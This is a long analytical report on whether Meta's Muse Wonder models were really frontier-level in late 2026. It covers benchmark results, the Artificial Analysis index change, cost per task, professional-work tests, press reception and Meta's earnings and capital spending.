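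The company admits that the models can give inaccurate or biased answers, make errors in multi-step reasoning and have trouble with spatial relationships. It recommends that a person confirm any action that can't be undone. This limits how much of a job the agent can do alone, and developers have to build the confirmation step into their own products.

Meta's press release, *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, promised a full report with more safety evaluations "soon". It is unclear whether Meta had published that report by early December 2026. Its report on the first Muse Spark came out 20 days after the model's release, and the same gap for Muse Wonder would have meant 1 November. Meta had earlier said that such reports would give its test results, its reasons for releasing a model and the places where its evaluations fell short. Outsiders would need those details to judge how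 close Muse Wonder came to the threshold and how well the safeguards held up when testers tried to get around them.

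## Benchmark evidence for and against the claim, October to December 2026

Meta's main evidence on release day was its own table of 14 benchmark rows, in which one of the two Wonder models came first seven times. Meta's results look weaker in a direct comparison with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which then led the Intelligence Index. The Stochastic Parrot's *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026) counts eight rows in which Muse Wonder Full beats Opus and six in which it loses. The ordinary Muse Wonder, which developers can build on, wins five and loses nine. The site is machine-run, but its count fits PyTorchKR's earlier description of the table.

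Neither result is far from an even split. If each of the 14 tests were a coin toss between two equally good models, a given model would win eight or more about 40% of the time, and five or fewer about 21% of the time. Counting wins also ignores their size, and Meta chose which tests to include. The table is decent evidence that the Wonder models belong in the same group as Opus, but it can't show which is better.

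Meta had more control over some rows of the table than others. Artificial Analysis calculated the Intelligence Index scores. For legal work, Meta used the Legal Agent Benchmark, written by Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers. Meta wrote MemoryBench itself. In July, for Muse Spark 1.1, Meta used competitors' published scores on coding and agent tests wherever they existed. If it did the same in October, some rows compare results from different test harnesses.

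### SWE-Marathon and MemoryBench

Meta cites SWE-Marathon, the test of long software projects, as evidence of "sustained execution". Muse Wonder Full's lead on the official leaderboard is a good result on a test that Meta did not write, though its score there is lower than in Meta's table.

The 1.8-point lead is too small to mean much, though. Even if the test had 1,000 tasks, chance alone could move each score by about three points either way, and tests of long projects usually have far fewer.

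On MemoryBench, Meta reports 85.6 for Muse Wonder, 85.5 for Muse Wonder Full, 81.5 for Opus 5.5, 81.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 79.0 for Claude Fable 5.1. According to The Stochastic Parrot, the model card's paragraph on the test doesn't give the number of questions. If the scores are percentages of questions answered correctly, the test would need about 630 questions for Muse Wonder's 4.1-point lead over Opus 5.5 to be statistically significant. With 100 questions, the difference could be off by about 10 points.

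The two Wonder models have almost identical scores, so whatever makes Full stronger elsewhere does not help it here. One possible explanation is that Meta taught both models the same memory skills in post-training. Another is that the test closely matches that training, in which case the lead would be weak evidence of how well the models remember things for real users.

The Stochastic Parrot tried to run its own test of Muse Wonder, but its policy of using only providers that keep no data blocked the request. It did give 24 recall questions to Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and two other models, but all four answered every question correctly, so the questions were too easy to rank them. The day after the release, Chen (2026) wrote in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that nobody outside Meta had published tests of Active Memory or Active Focus, the two abilities Meta advertised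 most. Meta's claim to lead on *personal* agents therefore rested almost entirely on its own measurements.

### Second place at launch

Artificial Analysis tested Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full on its Intelligence Index, which combined ten tests at the time. Chen reports that Muse Wonder Full scored 56, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and behind only Opus 5.5, which scored 58. GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53, and the ordinary Muse Wonder scored 52.

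Meta's best evidence came from an outside firm, which ran a broad set of tests on every model and scored Meta's best one two points below the top model, ahead of OpenAI's and Google's. On these numbers, "competitive with the best models in the world" was a fair description of Muse Wonder Full and a defensible one of Muse Wonder.

It held for 15 days. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis replaced the index with version 5.

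### What changed in version 5

The table draws on Artificial Analysis' announcement of version 5 and its description of its methods. "Private" means the firm or the test's creators keep the questions or answers secret.

| Test | Task | Weight | Private | In version 5 | Leader on 27 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects that produce files | 15% | Yes | Kept | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (1812) |
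| AutomationBench-AA | Automating work in business software | 5% | Yes | Kept | Gemini 4 Argon (78%) |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% | No | Kept | Muse Wonder Full (33%) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real open-source software | 15% | Yes | New | Claude Opus 5.5 (46%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks in a terminal | 10% | No | Kept | Kimi K3.1 Pro (67%) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research in a terminal | 15% | No | New | GPT-6 Astra (63%) |
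| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% | Yes | Upgraded | GPT-6 Astra (72%) |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual knowledge, and admitting ignorance | 15% | Yes | Upgraded | Claude Opus 5.5 (48) |
| HLE-Diamond | Very hard academic questions | 10% | No | Upgraded | Claude Opus 5.5 (68%) |

Artificial Analysis also dropped three tests: GDPval-AA (office work), SciCode (scientific programming) and AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts). The two new tests make up 30% of the total, the three upgraded ones 35%, and the unchanged ones the remaining 35%.

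Muse Wonder Full ranks first only on GDP.pdf. The test is a poor match for Meta's claim because the models use no tools, so it isn't an agent test. It is also one of the four public tests and counts for only 5% of the total.

Muse Wonder's lead on GDP.pdf is doubtful. The data company Surge AI, which created the test, runs its own leaderboard. Muse Wonder Full scores 33.2% there, almost the same as in Artificial Analysis' version, but GPT-6.1 Sol scores 35.0% and GPT-6 Astra 34.2%. Artificial Analysis' version has only 100 tasks, so chance can move each score by several points, even though the firm runs every task five times. The results are best read as a tie between several models.

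### The gap to the leaders

Here are the totals before and after the change. Muse Wonder's version 5 score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

| Model | At Meta's launch | Version 5 | Points behind Opus at launch | Points behind Opus on version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | 5 | 1 |
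| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 | 5 | 8 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 56 | at most 50 | 2 | at least 8 |
| Muse Wonder | 52 | 44 | 6 | 14 |

The limit for Muse Wonder Full is an inference, because Artificial Analysis' announcement gives the model's GDP.pdf result but not its total. Anthropic and OpenAI models filled the first five places, and Argon came next with 50. If Artificial Analysis had calculated a total for Full by the time of the announcement, it was no higher than Argon's.

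Muse Wonder's score fell by eight points, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the tests were different. Its gaps to other models are more informative, since the models being compared took the same tests each time. Muse Wonder's gap to Opus grew from 6 points to 14, and its gap to GPT-6 Astra grew from 1 point to 13. Meta had not changed Muse Wonder, which was almost level with Astra on the first mixture of tests and far behind it on the second.

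Chance can't explain a gap of that size. A rough upper estimate of the error in a version 5 total is

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(sum of w² × 0.25 / n),

where w is each test's weight and n its number of tasks. The estimate treats every task as pass or fail, which is not quite right for AA-Briefcase, and ignores the repeated runs that make most of the scores more precise. With the task numbers in Artificial Analysis' methodology, the margin is about 3.4 points. A 14-point gap is well outside that. The two points between Muse Wonder Full and Opus at launch were probably within it, so the launch scores never showed that Opus was the better model either.

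### How Muse Spark 1.3 went from 62 to 37

The choice of tests can change a model's score substantially. On 2 September, Artificial Analysis gave Muse Spark 1.3, an older Meta model, a score of 62 at max effort, but on version 5 of its tests it gives the model 37 at the same setting.

Part of the explanation is a test called Tau3-Banking, in which a model acts as a bank's customer service agent. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 52% on it, the highest score of any model at the time, compared with 35% for Muse Spark 1.2 at a lower effort setting. That gain contributed most to the new model's higher total. Five days later, Artificial Analysis released version 4.3 of the index. According to its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, this version replaced Tau3-Banking with AutomationBench-AA and moved to a new edition of Terminal-Bench.

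Other models did not fall nearly as far. MindStudio, which sells tools for building agents, noted in September that GPT-6 Astra had scored 61 on the index, behind Muse Spark 1.3. Astra scores 57 on version 5, and Meta's model has gone from one point ahead of it to 20 points behind.

Artificial Analysis' September headline that Meta had reached the frontier was accurate for the index it used at the time. But a ranking that falls sharply when the tests change was probably never a good measure of general ability. This is a reason for more caution about Muse Wonder's launch scores and, to some extent, about version 5 of the index, which the firm will also replace eventually.

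The AI researcher Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model designs, stores the version 4.3.2 and version 5 scores separately and dates every copy. Muse Wonder scores 44 on version 5 and its predecessor scores 37, a gain of seven points in less than six weeks.

### Why the gap grew

Version 5's new mixture of tests favours some models over others, and on the whole it favours Anthropic's and OpenAI's. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53 in mid-October, but they are seven points apart on version 5. If the new version were simply harder and spread all the models out, those two would have stayed roughly level. The best open-weights model also dropped back, so Meta was not the only company to lose ground.

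Based on the published results, more than 13 of the 14 points by which Muse Wonder trails Opus must come from the seven tests other than AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf. On AutomationBench-AA, Muse Wonder scores about 68%, level with Astra. The leader has 78%, so Opus can be at most 10 points ahead, which is worth half a point of the total. On GDP.pdf, Opus has no more than 33% and Muse Wonder has 30.8% in Surge's own test, a gap worth at most about a tenth of a point of the total.

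**Science** is a plausible source. A quarter of the total now comes from Terminal-Bench-Science and the physics test CritPt. Astra leads both, and its total rose by four points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose total of 46 is close to Muse Wonder's, shows how a model can lose ground there. It trails Opus by 34% to 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science, 45% to 61% on CritPt and 37% to 68% on HLE-Diamond, which includes many science questions. Those three tests cost it

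0.15 × 25 + 0.10 × 16 + 0.10 × 31 ≈ 8.5 points

of its 12-point deficit. Muse Wonder may have the same weakness, but two models can reach similar totals in very different ways.

**Tuning to public tests** would also produce a larger gap, because a model that Meta had trained on tasks like those in well-known benchmarks would lose that advantage on private ones. FrontierCode 2.0 is especially hard to prepare for because its developer, the coding company Cognition, launched it on the same day as version 5 and keeps its 132 tasks secret. A model gets no credit for a change to a program if the change fails any check that a maintainer would insist on.

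The small model Muse Ember shows a hint of this pattern. It beats Claude Haiku 5.5 on both public tests for which Artificial Analysis gives the two models' scores, Terminal-Bench 4.0 (40.9% to 32.8%) and GDP.pdf (22.8% to 20.8%). It does worse on the private tests FrontierCode (27.2% to 34.9%) and AA-Briefcase (1521 to 1574), but very well on AutomationBench-AA, which is also private. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, so the eight-point lead could be luck. Muse Ember is also a different model from Muse Wonder, so this is weak evidence of tuning.

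Effort settings affect scores more on version 5 than on version 4.3. The gain from the lowest setting to the highest grew from 10 points to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 20 to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Artificial Analysis ran Muse Wonder at max, so a low setting doesn't explain its score. But one company's model may do much more work at max than another's.

The cost figures allow a rough check. Muse Wonder costs $6.95 per task on version 5 and Opus $10.04, and Anthropic charges the same token prices as Meta. Muse Wonder therefore used about 31% fewer tokens, after allowing for the different prices of input and output. Opus scores 35 at low effort, for $0.98 per task, and 58 at max. If its score rises evenly with the logarithm of cost, then for $6.95 it would score

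35 + 23 × log(6.95/0.98) / log(10.04/0.98) ≈ 54.

That is still 10 points more than Muse Wonder, so unequal effort might explain about 4 of the 14 points.

The harness may account for some of the rest. Meta trained recent Muse models to work inside its own software, Muse Code, while Artificial Analysis runs FrontierCode and CritPt in its own harness. But customers who use Muse Wonder through the API will also run it outside Muse Code, so the lower score is the relevant one for them.

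These explanations overlap too much to separate. FrontierCode is new, private and run in an outside harness, so any of the three could explain a poor result for Muse Wonder. A low score on Terminal-Bench-Science, which is public, would suggest a weakness in science, while a low score on FrontierCode alone would suggest that tuning or the harness was responsible. Separating the causes further would require testing the models on private and public versions of the same kind of task, in the same harness and at the same cost. Raschka similarly argues that training data, post-training, tools and reasoning settings can all affect a score together.

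### Cost per task

Meta had kept its prices low through the summer. In September, Muse Spark 1.3 at xhigh effort cost $0.55 per task, less than any other model that scored 59 or more on the index at the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the same score, cost $0.95. Meta lost that advantage with Muse Wonder. The table gives costs on version 5.

| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 58 | $10.04 |
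| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | 55 | $1.27 |
| Muse Wonder (max) | 44 | $6.95 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 37 | $2.39 |
| Muse Ember (max) | 36 | $0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (low) | 35 | $0.98 |

GPT-6.1 Sol scores 11 points higher than Muse Wonder at less than a fifth of the cost. Astra also scores higher and costs slightly less. Muse Wonder is therefore not on the Pareto frontier of capability and cost, though Meta's small Muse Ember is.

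Muse Wonder cost more to run than Astra here despite its lower token prices. MindStudio lists Astra's launch prices as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, two and a half times what Meta charges for Muse Wonder. Meta also sells cached input at a 95% discount, for 20 cents per million tokens, according to Chen. If OpenAI had not changed its prices by late October and gives a similar discount, Muse Wonder must have used nearly three times as many tokens as Astra. Too little computation is therefore unlikely to explain why it scored below Astra.

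Costs from different versions of the index aren't comparable either. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* lists Opus at $5.98 per task on version 4.3.2, so the same model costs 68% more on version 5, presumably because the new tasks take longer.

Muse Wonder also costs almost three times as much per task as Meta's previous model, Muse Spark 1.3 at max, for a gain of seven points. Muse Ember matches Muse Wonder's score on AutomationBench-AA and costs about a fiftieth as much per task across the whole index. Muse Wonder Full has no comparable per-task cost because Meta sells it through Muse Code subscriptions of $50 to $200 a month instead of charging by the token.

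### Tests of professional work

Surge AI provides the best independent support for Meta's claim about professional agents. In its DAYJOB tests, an agent gets a realistic assignment and a collection of files, and must work out what needs doing. The tax test, for example, has 50 assignments and 1,789 files, and the agent has to spot problems the client may have overlooked. The other two tests in the table cover coding decisions that need a senior engineer's judgement (sudo L7) and instructions that depend on one another (ComplexConstraints). All the Muse Wonder results are for the ordinary model at max effort.

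| Test | Muse Wonder | Place | Leader | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAYJOB: Finance | 38.8% | 3rd | Claude Opus 5.5, 42.5% | 37.3% | 30.5% | 27.0% |
| DAYJOB: Healthcare | 31.2% | joint 3rd | Claude Opus 5.5, 48.3% | 28.4% | 23.6% | 22.0% |
| DAYJOB: Tax | 6.0% | 4th | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 10.8% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| ComplexConstraints | 67.9% | 4th | GPT-6 Astra, 70.8% | 70.8% | 70.3% | 64.8% |
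| sudo L7 | 16.1% | joint 8th | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 50.6% | 31.1% | 16.1% | 12.8% |

Only Anthropic's models beat Muse Wonder on the three DAYJOB tests. It finished ahead of every OpenAI and Google model that Surge tested, although its leads over Astra were small. In finance it also beat Claude Fable 5.1, which had led the Intelligence Index at the start of September. Anthropic's first models to beat it in finance were from the 5.5 generation, and Opus 5.5 came out that same month, so Meta was only weeks behind in this field. Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta released less than ten weeks before Muse Wonder, had scored only 6.8% on the finance test, though at a lower effort setting.

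These results support "competitive" quite well, but not "state of the art", since Muse Wonder comes first in none of the five tests. In healthcare it is 17 points behind Opus. The tax scores are too low to rank the models with much confidence. The difference between Muse Wonder's 6.0% and Opus's 9.2% amounts to fewer than two of the 50 assignments.

Muse Wonder is clearly weak at coding judgement. Surge describes sudo L7 as a test of choosing a design, noticing hidden risks and knowing when correct code still shouldn't be shipped. Sonnet passes about three times as many of the 60 tasks as Muse Wonder, and the gap of more than 34 points is far too large to be luck. Muse Wonder is level with Argon and slightly behind Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. These results are hard to reconcile with Meta's description of its models as delivering "frontier coding performance", unless Muse Wonder Full is much better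 than the ordinary model or the SWE-Marathon result reflects a narrower skill. A model could be good at completing long projects but bad at the decisions sudo L7 tests.

Surge is independent of Meta, but it sells training data to AI developers, and TechCrunch's sources named it as a supplier to the group that was building Meta's next models. Surge's tests may resemble the data it sells, which could help models trained on that data. Other developers may well have bought such data too, so it is hard to say whether this gives Meta an advantage.

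### The standing by December

Opus 5.5 held first place on version 5 for a day. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it. At least eight models from other companies then scored higher than Muse Wonder: the five leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Google's Carbon and Argon, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Muse Wonder was therefore ninth at best. Muse Wonder Full, which had at most 50 points, could have ranked seventh at best.

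Meta ranks higher when companies are compared by their best model, because Anthropic and OpenAI then count only once each. By that measure, Meta was fourth at best, and fifth if Muse Wonder Full scored below Kimi's 46.

In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra was already 13 points ahead of Muse Wonder, and OpenAI is very unlikely to have replaced it with a model 13 points worse. Meta's position has therefore almost certainly not improved, unless Meta also released a stronger model. Its newest model on 9 November was Muse Ember, which scores 36.

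Muse Wonder also trailed GPT-6 Astra, which Artificial Analysis had tested on 3 September, more than five weeks before Meta released Muse Wonder.

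## Press and investor reception, and what the return cost

On release day, journalists had little evidence beyond Meta's own benchmark table. Fried attributed the claims to the company and said to watch whether the advantages would hold up in independent testing and how quickly the technology would reach the billions of people who use Meta's apps. Axios' headline, however, called the models "frontier-class" without attribution. In *Fortune*'s technology newsletter the next morning, Nusca also attributed to Meta the comparison with OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*, did not mention rank in the headline and described them as models for running agents.

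*Fortune* also stated as fact, in a headline that day, that the Muse models had reached the frontier. Forlini's article was mainly about whether AI companies could agree to slow down, which is harder if one of them refuses. That argument partly depends on the headline being right, because the others could more safely ignore a company that was far behind. A week later, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) called Muse Wonder Meta's "first frontier model" in a background sentence.

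The columnist Siegler (2026), in *Meta Back at the AI Frontier • Sora as a Startup*, endorsed the claim with more reservations, congratulating Meta on "seemingly" getting back to the front. Siegler advised particular caution about Meta's own benchmarks after Llama 4 and linked to individual posts by early users who doubted the models' coding, 3D rendering and image generation. Muse Wonder produces only text, so the complaints about images may concern pictures it drew by writing code. Siegler also admitted having wrongly thought that Meta couldn't buy its way back to the front.

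Fried, Nusca and Siegler don't describe using the models themselves. Siegler had just started paying for a Meta subscription because of Wonder, but relied on the announcement and other people's posts. Artificial Analysis and Surge AI did the testing. All these articles appeared before 27 October, when the new Intelligence Index put Muse Wonder much further behind the leader. It is unclear whether any of the outlets returned to the claim afterwards.

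By then the coverage had shifted to money. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) highlighted Zuckerberg's expectation that the Muse agent would earn more per user than Meta's apps. The Associated Press's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) and Reuters' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (Global News, 2026) both highlighted the number of Muse accounts.

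### The October earnings call

In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the official transcript for 21 October, Zuckerberg calls Muse Wonder "our first frontier model". He evidently didn't count Muse Spark 1.3, which Artificial Analysis had said in September put Meta at the frontier. 财联社's *Meta财报带来惊喜* (2026), a Chinese news report, paraphrases a more modest claim by Susan Li, the finance chief, that Meta's models were increasingly competitive. She added that Meta would expand its business with corporate customers gradually, as they showed demand for it.

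Zuckerberg said Meta was already developing a model larger than Muse Wonder. According to the translated transcript in 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), he also promised a lighter model that would soon match Muse Wonder's intelligence at a lower cost. By 9 November Meta had released Muse Ember, which is very cheap but scores well below Muse Wonder. Either Zuckerberg meant a different model or Meta missed the target.

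He also explained that Meta hoped to earn back the large fixed cost of training by selling the model in as many ways as it could, through its API, Muse Code and services for companies. That requires customers to choose Muse Wonder over competitors such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which is better and much cheaper on the new index.

The Muse agent was still limited to the United States and Canada, partly because running it took so much computing power. Zuckerberg expected Meta to make it at least ten times as efficient within a year, and to build enough capacity for more than a billion users over several years. That is about 100 times the number of people who had set up an agent by October. If they all used it as much as the first users did, the agent would need ten times its current computing power, even after a tenfold gain in efficiency.

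### Capital spending and free cash flow

Capital spending is money for assets that last for years, which at Meta are mostly servers, data centres and networks. In April, Meta (2026) forecast $125 billion to $145 billion for the year. It later raised the lower end to $130 billion and then, in October, to $135 billion, but left the upper end unchanged. The October range is 88% to 101% higher than the $72 billion spent in 2025. At this pace, the Scale AI investment equals about five weeks of capital spending.

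The table combines figures from Gerut, Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) and 杨 (2026), *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*. The operating cash flow for 2025 is that quarter's free cash flow plus capital spending.

| July to September | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $51.2 billion | $64.6 billion | +26% |
| Operating income, without the legal settlement | $20.5 billion | $22.9 billion | +11% |
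| Operating cash flow | $30.0 billion | $32.8 billion | +9% |
| Capital spending | $19.4 billion | $34.9 billion | +80% |
| Free cash flow | $10.6 billion | −$2.1 billion | −$12.7 billion |

Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from its operations after capital spending. For this quarter it was

$32.79 billion − $34.91 billion = −$2.12 billion,

Meta's free cash flow turned negative for the first time since 2012, according to 金融界's *自由现金流转负，Meta仍继续押注AI，市场为何没有选择抛售？* (2026). It would have been about −$8.3 billion if Meta had spent the $41.1 billion that analysts expected.

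Veiga reported that net profit had more than tripled, while Xinhua reported a 37% fall in operating profit. Both were right. A one-off tax charge had reduced net profit a year earlier, which made this year's increase larger. Operating profit fell because of a $9.9 billion charge for a settlement with US states over teenagers' mental health, and would have risen 11% without it. The settlement probably explains little of the negative cash flow, because Meta will pay the states over about a decade.

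Capital spending also reduces profit much more slowly than it reduces cash, so most of its effect on Meta's profit is still to come. Meta pays for a server at once but spreads the cost over the server's useful life in its accounts. If Meta spends $140 billion in 2026 and its purchases last seven years on average (an assumption, since buildings last longer than chips), that would add $20 billion to its costs every year until 2033. This is more than a fifth of annual operating profit at the third quarter's rate, excluding the settlement.

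At the end of September, Meta had $82.4 billion in cash and securities and $83.7 billion of debt. 东方财富网's *Meta预计2026年资本开支最高1450亿美元 计划通过股权融资等方式支持AI投资* (2026) lists Meta's planned sources of money as operations, debt, partnerships and new shares. Meta will create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, so it can raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control. If it sold many of these shares, existing shareholders would still own a smaller part of the company. Meta had no specific plan to do so, but EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026) cites a filing in which the company said it might need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years.

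### Spending on Muse and on advertising

Nobody outside Meta can work out how much of this money went into the Muse models. Meta's accounts have two segments, one for its apps and one for headsets and glasses (Reality Labs), and neither lists Muse separately. Meta also does not break down its capital spending by purpose. Many of the same data centres can train Muse models, run the Muse agent, and select the posts and advertisements that people see on Instagram.

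Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion in revenue for the quarter, or almost 98%. Other revenue from its apps was $1.1 billion, mostly from paid WhatsApp messages and subscriptions. If Meta counts its Muse income there, the models and the agent together brought in less than 1.7% of revenue, and probably much less. None of it came from Muse Wonder, which Meta released 12 days after the quarter ended.

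The advertising business did benefit from AI, but mostly from Meta's recommendation systems, which predict what each person will watch or click. Even a small improvement to them adds up across 3.64 billion daily users. On the call, Li said that one change to the ranking of Instagram's short videos had increased time spent watching them by more than 4%. A new system for finding posts on Facebook, which uses ideas from language models, increased viewing of short videos there by 1%. Meta could make improvements like these without owning a frontier language model.

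Meta showed 10% more advertisements than a year earlier, and the average price rose 14%. Together these changes give

1.10 × 1.14 ≈ 1.25,

which accounts for nearly all of the 26% growth in advertising revenue. Li attributed the higher price to more effective advertisements and a stronger economy. The larger number of advertisements came from more users, more time spent in the apps and changes to how Meta places advertisements. AI probably contributed to several of these, but Meta didn't say how much.

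Muse models are also starting to help Meta's older business. Zuckerberg said Meta was testing Muse Wonder as a tool for improving its recommendation and advertising systems. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) reports that Muse models also reduced the cost of processing content in offline evaluations, which normally use stored data instead of live traffic. In July, Meta (2026) told investors that 9 million small businesses used at least one of its AI ad-making tools, and that its image model, Muse Image, would improve these tools. If such projects work at full scale, Meta will recover some of its Muse spending through advertising, though that amount will be hard to identify.

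### Demand for the Muse agent

More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent by the October call, about six weeks after its launch. About 25% of them, or roughly 2.5 million people, used it on any given day. Zuckerberg said this was more than twice the starting level of Threads, Meta's social network. These are Meta's own figures, and early adopters may be unusually keen, but the figures indicate that the free product was popular.

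Shopping was the most common use. More than a quarter of users shopped with the agent, and the average purchase was over $200. If 2.5 million people each made one $200 purchase, they would have spent $500 million. Meta plans to charge merchants a fee. At a hypothetical rate of 2%, it would have brought in $10 million on those purchases, or about 20 minutes of the company's total revenue.

Meta's financial statements don't separate subscriptions to the agent and Muse Code from its other subscriptions. Without the number of subscribers, the 10 million accounts are very weak evidence of how many people will pay.

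The most optimistic forecast in the coverage came from Benjamin Black, an analyst at the investment bank Deutsche Bank. Black suggested that the Muse agent could account for up to 8% of Meta's revenue by 2030, or about $36 billion, Nusca reported. This is a bank's upper estimate of an income that barely exists yet. It implies total revenue of

$36 billion / 0.08 = $450 billion,

compared with $201 billion in 2025, so it also assumes that the whole company grows by about 17% a year. To reach $36 billion from $20 monthly subscriptions alone, Meta would need 150 million subscribers. From a 2% fee alone, it would need $1.8 trillion of purchases a year.

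This would very probably cover the salaries of Meta's AI engineers, although Nusca joked that it wouldn't. Share-based pay for all of Meta's employees was running at about $19 billion a year in mid-2025. Data centres are harder to cover, since even $36 billion of revenue in 2030, before any expenses, is only about a quarter of what Meta is spending on capital projects in 2026.

### Share prices and user numbers as evidence

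The Muse agent's early success helped Meta's shares to their best month since 2022 in September, according to Cailian Press (财联社). Muse Wonder didn't come out until 12 October, so investors can't have been reacting to its performance. They may have expected better models, but they were also valuing the agent as a business.

After the October results, Meta's shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading on Wednesday, Gerut reported, then fell sharply on Thursday. Euronews credited AI in its headline, *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth* (2026). Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, connected the fall with investors' growing worries about data-centre spending. A New Mexico judge had also ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over an old privacy scandal, but that news was already out when the shares rose.

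A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn from its whole business, and Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising. Even the best model in the world can lose a company money, and a mediocre one can be very profitable if it suits the company's customers.

The user count has a similar problem. Those 10 million people signed up over six weeks, and Muse Wonder had not been released for the first five. Meta then planned to bring it to paying subscribers first. Most of them had therefore chosen a free, convenient product that ran on older models. The agent's popularity is good evidence that Meta can turn a model into something people want, which it had struggled to do with Llama 4.

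Zuckerberg said that Muse Wonder improved the agent's quality, and 东方财富网's translation adds that it increased use and retention. These results would be useful evidence that Muse Wonder is better than Muse Spark for this job if Meta compared users who were given the new model with users who kept the old one. To learn whether it is as good as Claude or GPT, Meta would have to run the agent on those models too.

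### The dispute over the spending

Meta committed most of the money before it knew whether the models would work. Zuckerberg told *Cheeky Pint* that at the end of 2025 the company was about to commit $100 billion or $200 billion even though "we haven't seen the models yet," and that he asked Wang whether he was sure.

The best case for the spending is that Meta could benefit from it even if Muse failed. David Wagner, an equity portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, told 金融界 that the quarter's fast growth supported the view that AI was materially improving the existing business. Quarterly advertising revenue was $13 billion higher than a year earlier, or $52 billion at an annual rate. If AI caused about 40% of that increase, the extra revenue would roughly cover the $20 billion in yearly costs from the example above, before other expenses. If demand for Muse disappoints, Meta can use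 many of the chips for recommendations or sell access to them. Meta also generated almost $97 billion in operating cash flow in the first nine months of 2026, so it can survive an expensive mistake.

Having its own model also makes Meta less dependent on competitors. In March 2026, its leaders discussed licensing Google's Gemini. Li said in October that AI tokens bought from other companies were still one reason Meta's expenses were rising. A supplier can raise its prices or refuse to serve a product that competes with its own, which would be a serious risk for an agent with a billion users.

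The strongest case against the spending rests on the same results. Revenue rose 26%, but operating profit excluding the settlement rose only 11%, and most of the cost of the new data centres has yet to appear in the accounts. Melissa Otto, who heads research at S&P Global's Visible Alpha, wrote that investors still wanted to know how the spending would turn into returns for them. They had reason to ask, given Meta's record with Reality Labs, which Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* had described a year earlier as a "scarring" misallocation of capital, though its analyst was less pessimistic about AI. Reality Labs lost another $4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Meta expects it to lose $18 billion to $19 billion over the year.

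Critics can also accept everything Wagner says about advertising and still question Meta's decision to train its own language model. Better recommendations justify buying chips for recommendations, but Meta might have got most of that benefit while licensing a rival's language model. To justify training Muse, Meta has to show that it earns or saves enough, compared with a licensed model, to more than cover its training costs.

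The critics are right that the advertising results don't show whether the Muse models are worth their cost. Meta's AI spending as a whole looks affordable and at least partly productive, but the case for Muse depends on income that Meta hasn't yet earned and savings it hasn't published. Meta could settle much of the argument by reporting Muse's revenue and computing costs separately. 东方财富网's summary of the call suggests that the new AI businesses may start adding revenue in 2027, but that large-scale sales will take longer.
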